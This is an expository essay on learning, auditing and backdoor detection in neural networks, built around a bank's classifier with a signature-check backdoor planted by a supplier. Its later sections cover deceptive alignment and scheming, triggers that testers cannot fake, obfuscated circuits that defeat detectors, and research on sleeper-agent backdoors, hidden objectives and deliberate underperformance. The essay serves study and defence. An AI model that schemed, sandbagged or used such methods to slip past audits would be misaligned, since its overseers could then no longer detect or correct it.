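Parity shows how much the steps help. Suppose there are 128 input bits, the hidden subset contains 63 of them, and s of those 63 are 1. The text can list the binary digits of s, starting with the most significant. The first token is 1 if s ≥ 32, the second is 1 if s minus 32 times the first token is at least 16, and so on. The sixth and last token is the parity.

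Each of the six tokens is a threshold function of the input and the earlier tokens. The first is a majority vote of the 63 hidden bits, so it has a correlation of about 0.1 with each of them and none with the other 65. With ten thousand examples, these correlations can be estimated to within about 0.01, which is enough to identify nearly the whole subset. Without the intermediate tokens, the typical signal was about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. In general, the number of tokens only has to grow like log n.

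Computing more in each step would save tokens but make each step harder to learn. Malach analyses a model in which every token is the parity of up to k earlier bits. With k = 2, computing the parity of 64 bits takes 63 tokens, and there are about 2,000 candidate pairs of bits for the first token. With k = 8, it takes nine tokens, but there are about 4.4 billion candidate sets of eight bits for the first.

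Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same effect with images. Each input was a set of k pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. They trained one network only on this label and gave another the slope of every line as well. The second did much better after 2,500 steps than the first did after 20,000, and for larger k the first made no progress.

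Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that showed every step of the school method. On 1,000 new problems the network got 96.9% exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time. GPT-4 had no special training for the task, so this isn't a fair comparison of architectures. A transformer with 70 million parameters, trained on the same worked solutions, got only 72% of the individual digits right, so training on the steps doesn't guarantee success.

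*Position* (2025) derives a version of Malach's theorem from the fact that efficiently computable functions break down into simple functions with few inputs each. It suggests this may explain the complex reasoning of current language models. That is plausible for tasks such as arithmetic, where people write out the steps, but less so for a signature check, because hardly anyone writes out its gates.

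### Algorithms that training has found

Some networks find an algorithm from inputs and answers alone. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the rest correctly.

The method it had learned treats the numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers k, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, does the same for b, and combines them with the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer c by

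cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, so a single value of k separates them poorly. The network adds up the scores for several values (five in the main example), and wrong answers that do well for one usually do badly for another.

This method is a clear case of an algorithm that arises in ordinary training, since nobody supplied it. But the task is unusually favourable to learning, because the whole function fits in a small table and training covered nearly a third of it. The same fraction of the inputs to a 128-bit cipher would be about 10^38 examples. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that changing the architecture can lead to a different algorithm for the same task, so knowing the task isn't enough to predict the circuit.

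In recent work on exact learning, researchers have given training more help. Artur Back de Luca, George Giapitzakis and Kimon Fountoulakis proved in 2025 that ensembles of two-layer networks can, with high probability, learn to add and multiply binary numbers exactly. They can also learn an instruction much like SUBLEQ, which is enough to run any program. The number of training examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. However, the researchers choose the examples to isolate the rule for each bit, and the proof assumes infinitely wide layers. Ito and colleagues' looped transformers, which learned to evaluate Boolean expressions without error, also had help, because their architecture contained most of the algorithm from the start.

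In all the successful cases, training could make progress one part at a time. A three-bit parity has few enough candidates for training to detect its signal, each frequency in the modular addition network improves the scores a little, and a worked solution provides a separate target for every step. A signature check has no parts that are useful on their own, since a check with one wrong gate may be no more useful than no check at all.

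The hardness theorems don't strictly rule out an accidental check, because they concern the search for one particular key and an unplanned check could use any key. But its gates would have to form without guidance from the gradient, and even the finished check would not lower the error on ordinary data.

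## What universality implies about auditing a trained model

The bank would like an audit that can rule out hidden behaviour in its classifier, whether it bought the classifier or trained it. The results so far suggest an argument that no such audit exists.

1. A network can contain any efficient computation that fits in it.
2. Some of these computations are invisible to every efficient test, whether the test uses the network's answers or its weights.
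3. The bank's network may contain one of them.
4. So no efficient general audit can rule out a hidden computation in the bank's network.

Exact embedding establishes the first premise, as long as the network has enough width, depth and precision. The second premise is better supported for tests that only query the network, which can miss a signature check if one-way functions exist. For tests that read the weights, the proofs cover only obfuscated networks and a few kinds of random layer. The third premise is true if "may" only means that nothing rules it out, but that doesn't make it likely. Ordinary training almost certainly won't produce a signature check, though a dishonest supplier can write one into the weights.

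The conclusion is also ambiguous. The first two premises imply that no efficient audit is right about every network, but not that every audit fails on the bank's network. No theorem could show that every audit fails on a single fixed network, because either the audit that always answers "pass" or the one that always answers "fail" is right about it. This is why the cryptographic theorems concern networks built with a random key.

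| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No efficient audit is right about every network | Follows from premises 1 and 2 |
| A supplier can generate networks about which every efficient audit does little better than guessing | True of the white-box constructions in an earlier section, under cryptographic assumptions |
| No efficient audit is right about this particular network | False for any single network |

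An audit can also avoid the problem by failing every network it can't certify. It will then reject some honest networks, but the bank may be willing to accept those rejections.

### Decidable, but sometimes intractable

An algorithm can determine whether the classifier ever approves someone with no income, although trying every application would take far too long. A feedforward network always stops after its last layer, and if an application has 320 bits, there are only about 2 × 10^96 possible applications. People sometimes overstate the argument by citing Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. His proof depends on programs that might run forever, so it doesn't apply to feedforward networks.

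The same is true of a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input. Rice's theorem does apply to idealised systems with unlimited memory, such as the recurrent networks with exact arithmetic described in an earlier section.

Even if the inputs are real numbers, the question is decidable for ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with k of them has at most 2^k on-off patterns. Within one pattern the network is linear, and linear programming can efficiently check whether any input fits.

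*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a faster method could work for all networks. Given a ReLU network and a list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the task is to decide whether some input meets them all. For example, the bank could ask whether any application with an income below 10,000 gets a score above 0.9. The paper shows that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but an efficient method for deciding every case would also give efficient methods for a large family of other problems, for which none is known.

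Their proof is an exact embedding. It starts from a logical formula such as (x OR y OR NOT z) AND (NOT x OR z OR w), and the question is whether some assignment makes the formula true. Each bracket becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The last neuron adds these values. The total equals the number of brackets only if the formula is true, so deciding whether the network can reach that total is as hard as solving the formula.

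The proof also has to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues do this by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But this condition also allows x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring the result to be exactly ε would allow only x = 0 and x = 1.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repair flaws in the proof and show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. However, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

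Actual networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network has up to 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns, but the verifier guesses whether a neuron is on only when other steps fail, and it could ignore many of the neurons. It proved, for instance, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process images, also notes that many cases require no such guesses.

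The reason to expect verification to fail is stronger for Snoogle's classifier. Suppose an efficient verifier could answer every question of this kind about it. A forger could take an application that the host network refuses regardless of its last bits, and ask whether any approved version has a signature that starts with 1. The answer gives the forger a possible first bit, and the forger can find the remaining bits the same way, so 512 questions would be enough to forge a 512-bit signature. If the signatures are secure, then, no efficient verifier can answer all these questions for more than a negligible fraction of Snoogle's keys.

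### Searching for the part that matters

An auditor who reads the weights wants to reduce the network to the neurons responsible for its behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this is for ordinary feedforward networks. They call a set of neurons sufficient if running it alone gives the same output as running the whole network. The requirement can be local, covering only known inputs, or global, covering every possible input.

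Many versions of the search for a small sufficient set are NP-hard, and limiting the network's depth doesn't make them tractable. For many of these, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee an approximate answer.

They do find easier tasks that are still useful, such as identifying a sufficient set of neurons that contains at least one it can't do without, even if some of the others are superfluous. For a single input, an auditor can put the neurons in order and remove them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

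These local methods are poorly suited to finding backdoors. Snoogle's signature check stays off on ordinary applications, so a sufficient set for those applications can omit the check entirely. The auditor would then have a correct explanation of every known decision without seeing the backdoor. A global search would have to keep the check, but it would also have to cover every possible input, which made verification hard.

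### A condition that testers can't produce

Alignment theorists worry about hidden behaviour that nobody planted. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that current training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve average behaviour on the training distribution but don't give good worst-case guarantees. An AI system might work out whether it is in training, behave well during training and behave badly later, which is called deceptive alignment, or scheming.

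Testers can try to trigger the bad behaviour by imitating real use, for example with a false date or invented news reports. Theorists often use the factors of a large number to show that this can't always work. Suppose a system behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. The system can check them with one multiplication, which needs about 10.5 million gates by the school method. Testers can't fake this trigger as they could a date, because only the real factors pass the check, and no known method can find those in a reasonable time on existing computers. In 2020, factoring an 829-bit number took about 2,700 years of processor time.

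The example is harder to catch by testing than by auditing. An engineer who found the multiplication in the weights would know that the factors were the trigger, and a monitor could block any input that contained them. Ordinary training would also be unlikely to produce this check, for the same reasons as with a signature. A system capable of planning might adopt the rule deliberately and do the multiplication only when someone supplied candidate factors. That would require no dedicated circuit, but the system would already have to have chosen to deceive its trainers.

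The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, compares the deceptive system to a backdoored model. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original model corresponds to a system that behaves well everywhere, the trigger to any input that makes the deceptive system misbehave, and the attacker to training. The basic difficulty, according to ARC, is that an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic for training.

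The comparison also suggests that it is easier for an auditor to check whether each input is the trigger as it arrives than to decide in advance whether the model has a trigger.

### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this task into a game between an attacker and a defender, in which every function takes n bits and returns 0 or 1.

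1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class that both players know.
2. The game draws a trigger x\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

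The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the method.

If the attacker could choose the trigger x\*, they could pick two functions that differ only at x\* and decide at random which to call the original, so f and f\* would be interchangeable. The trigger therefore has to be chosen at random after f is fixed.

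A class of password checks like the one in earlier sections shows why the order matters. If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, they could choose the function with password x\* as f and a function with some other random password as f\*. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a random password function and an input that isn't its password, and could only guess. In the correct order, f almost certainly outputs 0 at x\*, so f\* must output 1 there. The defender can run the function on the input and raise the alarm if it outputs 1.

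### Defending by learning

With unlimited computing time, what matters is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number d of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore reliable if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

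The defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the given input. They draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, label them with the function they were given, and learn a new function from these examples. The chance that a batch includes any input on which f and f\* differ is at most 1/5, so most batches contain only labels that match f. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the learned functions differ from the given one on that input. The proof bounds the defender's chance of losing by about 15dε.

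For example, by the earlier counting argument, a network with a million 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 16 million. If the backdoor changes at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the applications, the defender loses less than 1% of the time. The procedure isn't practical, because each batch needs five billion examples and the general learning method takes exponential time.

This defence gets easier as the trigger gets rarer, although ordinary testing gets harder. A smaller ε gives the attacker fewer functions to choose from and lets the defender learn from larger batches without meeting a changed input. But if ε is about 1/d, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs that the class can label in any way and change the label of one. Every labelling is then equally normal, so the defender cannot detect the change.

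Instead of learning, the defender can sample functions at random from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the given one, and compare their outputs on the suspicious input. This gives almost the same confidence. It also helps the bank because the defender can measure how often the sampled functions disagree with the given network. If they rarely do, and ε is small enough, the defence works for that network even if it has no useful guarantee for the whole class.

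The game doesn't cover Snoogle's signature backdoor. The game requires the trigger to be distributed like an ordinary input, and ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature.

### Which classes an efficient defender can protect

A real defender has limited time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any chosen confidence as long as ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial. Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is efficiently defendable, since the defender can use that algorithm in the voting method.

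The converse fails, at least if the functions can look up values in a shared random table. Take 2ⁿ functions with independent random values. Almost any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose. But no efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. This separation is slightly unsatisfying because the defender wins without doing anything. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which a valid backdoor always exists, but the function's description openly lists the changed input.

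Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million therefore reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

Suppose f and f\* differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of the inputs. They give different answers to every input that follows the same two paths as x\*, one in each tree. The two paths must therefore test at least 60 bits between them, or these inputs would make up more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total. Since x\* is random, its path in f is almost certainly shorter than 30, so its path in f\* must be longer than 30. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

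Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computes its answer. It needs no examples or learning. A similar defence for Boolean formulas could look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but a formula found by Thomas Read gets around it. With four inputs, the original is x₄x₃, where writing variables side by side means AND, and the backdoored version is

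((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the second formula receives every combination of bits at least one time in eight, and this remains true when the pattern is extended to more inputs. Expanding the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which makes the rare condition x₁x₂x₃ easy to see. So the defence might still work if the defender rewrites the formula first.

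| Class of functions | Can a defender detect the trigger? |
|---|---|
| VC dimension d, with ε much smaller than 1/d | Yes, with unlimited computing time |
| Efficiently learnable | Yes, efficiently |
| Small decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time of one evaluation |
| Polynomial-size circuits with depth proportional to log n | Open question |
| All polynomial-size circuits | Not efficiently, if one-way functions and iO exist |

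### The cryptographic limit

The result in the last row uses a pseudorandom function that can be "punctured". Someone with the secret key K can make a punctured key that works for every input except one, x\*, whose output still looks like a random bit.

The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function. To make f\*, the attacker punctures the key at x\*, writes the wrong output bit for x\* into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The two functions differ only at x\*.

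The proof compares f and f\* with a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit. This circuit computes the same function as f, so by the definition of iO no efficient defender can tell the obfuscated versions of the two apart. The third circuit differs from f\* only in the stored bit, and without K nobody can efficiently tell the correct bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

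The result also applies to neural networks because they can embed circuits exactly. The translation from circuits to networks is efficient and public, so a defender who could protect all polynomial-size networks could also protect circuits by translating them first.

### Where the analogy breaks down

These results give some support to monitoring for deceptive alignment. ARC argues that if a deceptive model misbehaved on much more than 1/d of its training inputs, training would remove the misbehaviour. A model that is still deceptive after training should therefore have a small ε, and detection is possible in that case with unlimited computing time. The argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

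The defence by learning works because the trigger is random. A deceptive model would misbehave in situations picked out by its own reasoning, where the defender's examples might not help to predict good behaviour. A new model trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. Sampling similar functions might also fail, because a preference for simple or general functions might favour deceptive ones. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a detector can recognise how a model concludes that it is no longer in training, it doesn't matter much how the trigger arose.

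They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuit in their proof. ARC adds that trained networks are already hard to read in an informal sense, so obfuscation could still be a practical problem. This concern is reasonable, but difficulty for today's researchers is much weaker evidence than a proof that no efficient method exists.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Deciding whether a network with just two hidden threshold neurons can fit a given dataset is NP-complete, but this doesn't make every practical case hard.

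### Watching the training

A defender with the key K could easily beat the cryptographic attacker by computing the correct output at x\*. Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of training might help with deceptive alignment in the same way. They propose studying games in which the defender gets more information about how the attacker built the function.

Verifying the training blocks some attacks by a supplier like Snoogle. If the bank has the program, the data and the random numbers, it can repeat the training, and a signature check added afterwards would show up as a difference in the weights. Repeating all of the training takes as much computation as the original run, so in 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers save intermediate weights and let a verifier repeat selected steps. Spot checks are less reliable, since checking 100 steps out of 10,000 finds a single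 false step only 1% of the time. The verifier also has to accept small discrepancies, because machines round numbers differently.

Verification shows that the agreed procedure produced the weights, but the procedure may have been bad. Verification won't expose a backdoor that came from the agreed data, or a deceptive model that arose without tampering. As the cosine backdoor showed, the bank also has to know that the random numbers were generated honestly.

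### Networks made of readable gates

Another reply is to use networks whose parts have a clear meaning. In the architecture of *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, every neuron selects two values from the previous layer and applies one of the 16 two-input gates. The trainable weights set the probabilities of these choices. For every setting of the weights, a random draw of the choices gives a valid Boolean circuit with probability 1 (Theorem 7).

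The architecture can also represent any Boolean function with probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough neurons (Theorem 8). If the function depends on at most about log B of its B input bits, the number of neurons only has to grow like B log B (Theorem 9).

In tests on small logical formulas, the model reproduced the whole truth table in 97.1% of cases, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ordinary ReLU networks of three sizes. The training data contained the complete tables, so the tests don't measure how well either kind of network handles new inputs. The researchers also counted the neurons that take at most two different values over all bit inputs. All neurons in the new architecture meet this condition, compared with only about 20% in the ReLU networks overall and about 10% in their first hidden layer.

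The count is a questionable measure of whether a ReLU network is doing logic. In the exact ReLU gate for XOR, the neuron ReLU(x + y) takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it would fail the test.

More importantly, a circuit can be unreadable even when each of its gates is readable. An obfuscated circuit also consists of simple gates, and by Theorem 8 this architecture can represent the function that any such circuit computes. Universality therefore makes auditing harder here too. Ruling out a signature check would require an architecture that can't represent one, such as one that allows only small decision trees. The bank might accept that restriction for loans, but an architecture this limited couldn't do most of what people use large networks for.

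### Backdoors that researchers have trained in

The evidence from experiments on language models is more mixed than the theorems. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular marker. In one test, they found prompts without the marker that produced the same bad behaviour, and trained the models not to respond that way. This removed the behaviour on those prompts but left it unchanged when the marker appeared. Safety training removed less of the backdoor behaviour in larger models.

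Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to detect the misbehaviour from the models' internal activations. They built simple linear detectors from generic pairs of statements, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detectors were built without any examples of the trigger, but their AUROC scores were above 99%, which means they ranked a prompt that triggers the backdoor above one that doesn't more than 99% of the time.

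Even a detector this good can be hard to use when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggers and flags 1% of ordinary prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches. MacDiarmid and colleagues also caution that deception that arises naturally may not be as visible as the behaviour they trained into their models.

Audits of whole models have had varied results. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. In the same year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform on purpose under certain conditions.

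None of these models contained a cryptographic check, so the detection rates don't contradict the theorems. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detectors seem to work because the models represent their intention to misbehave in a way that resembles their answers to ordinary questions. An embedded signature check doesn't need such a representation, and asking the model about danger wouldn't activate it.
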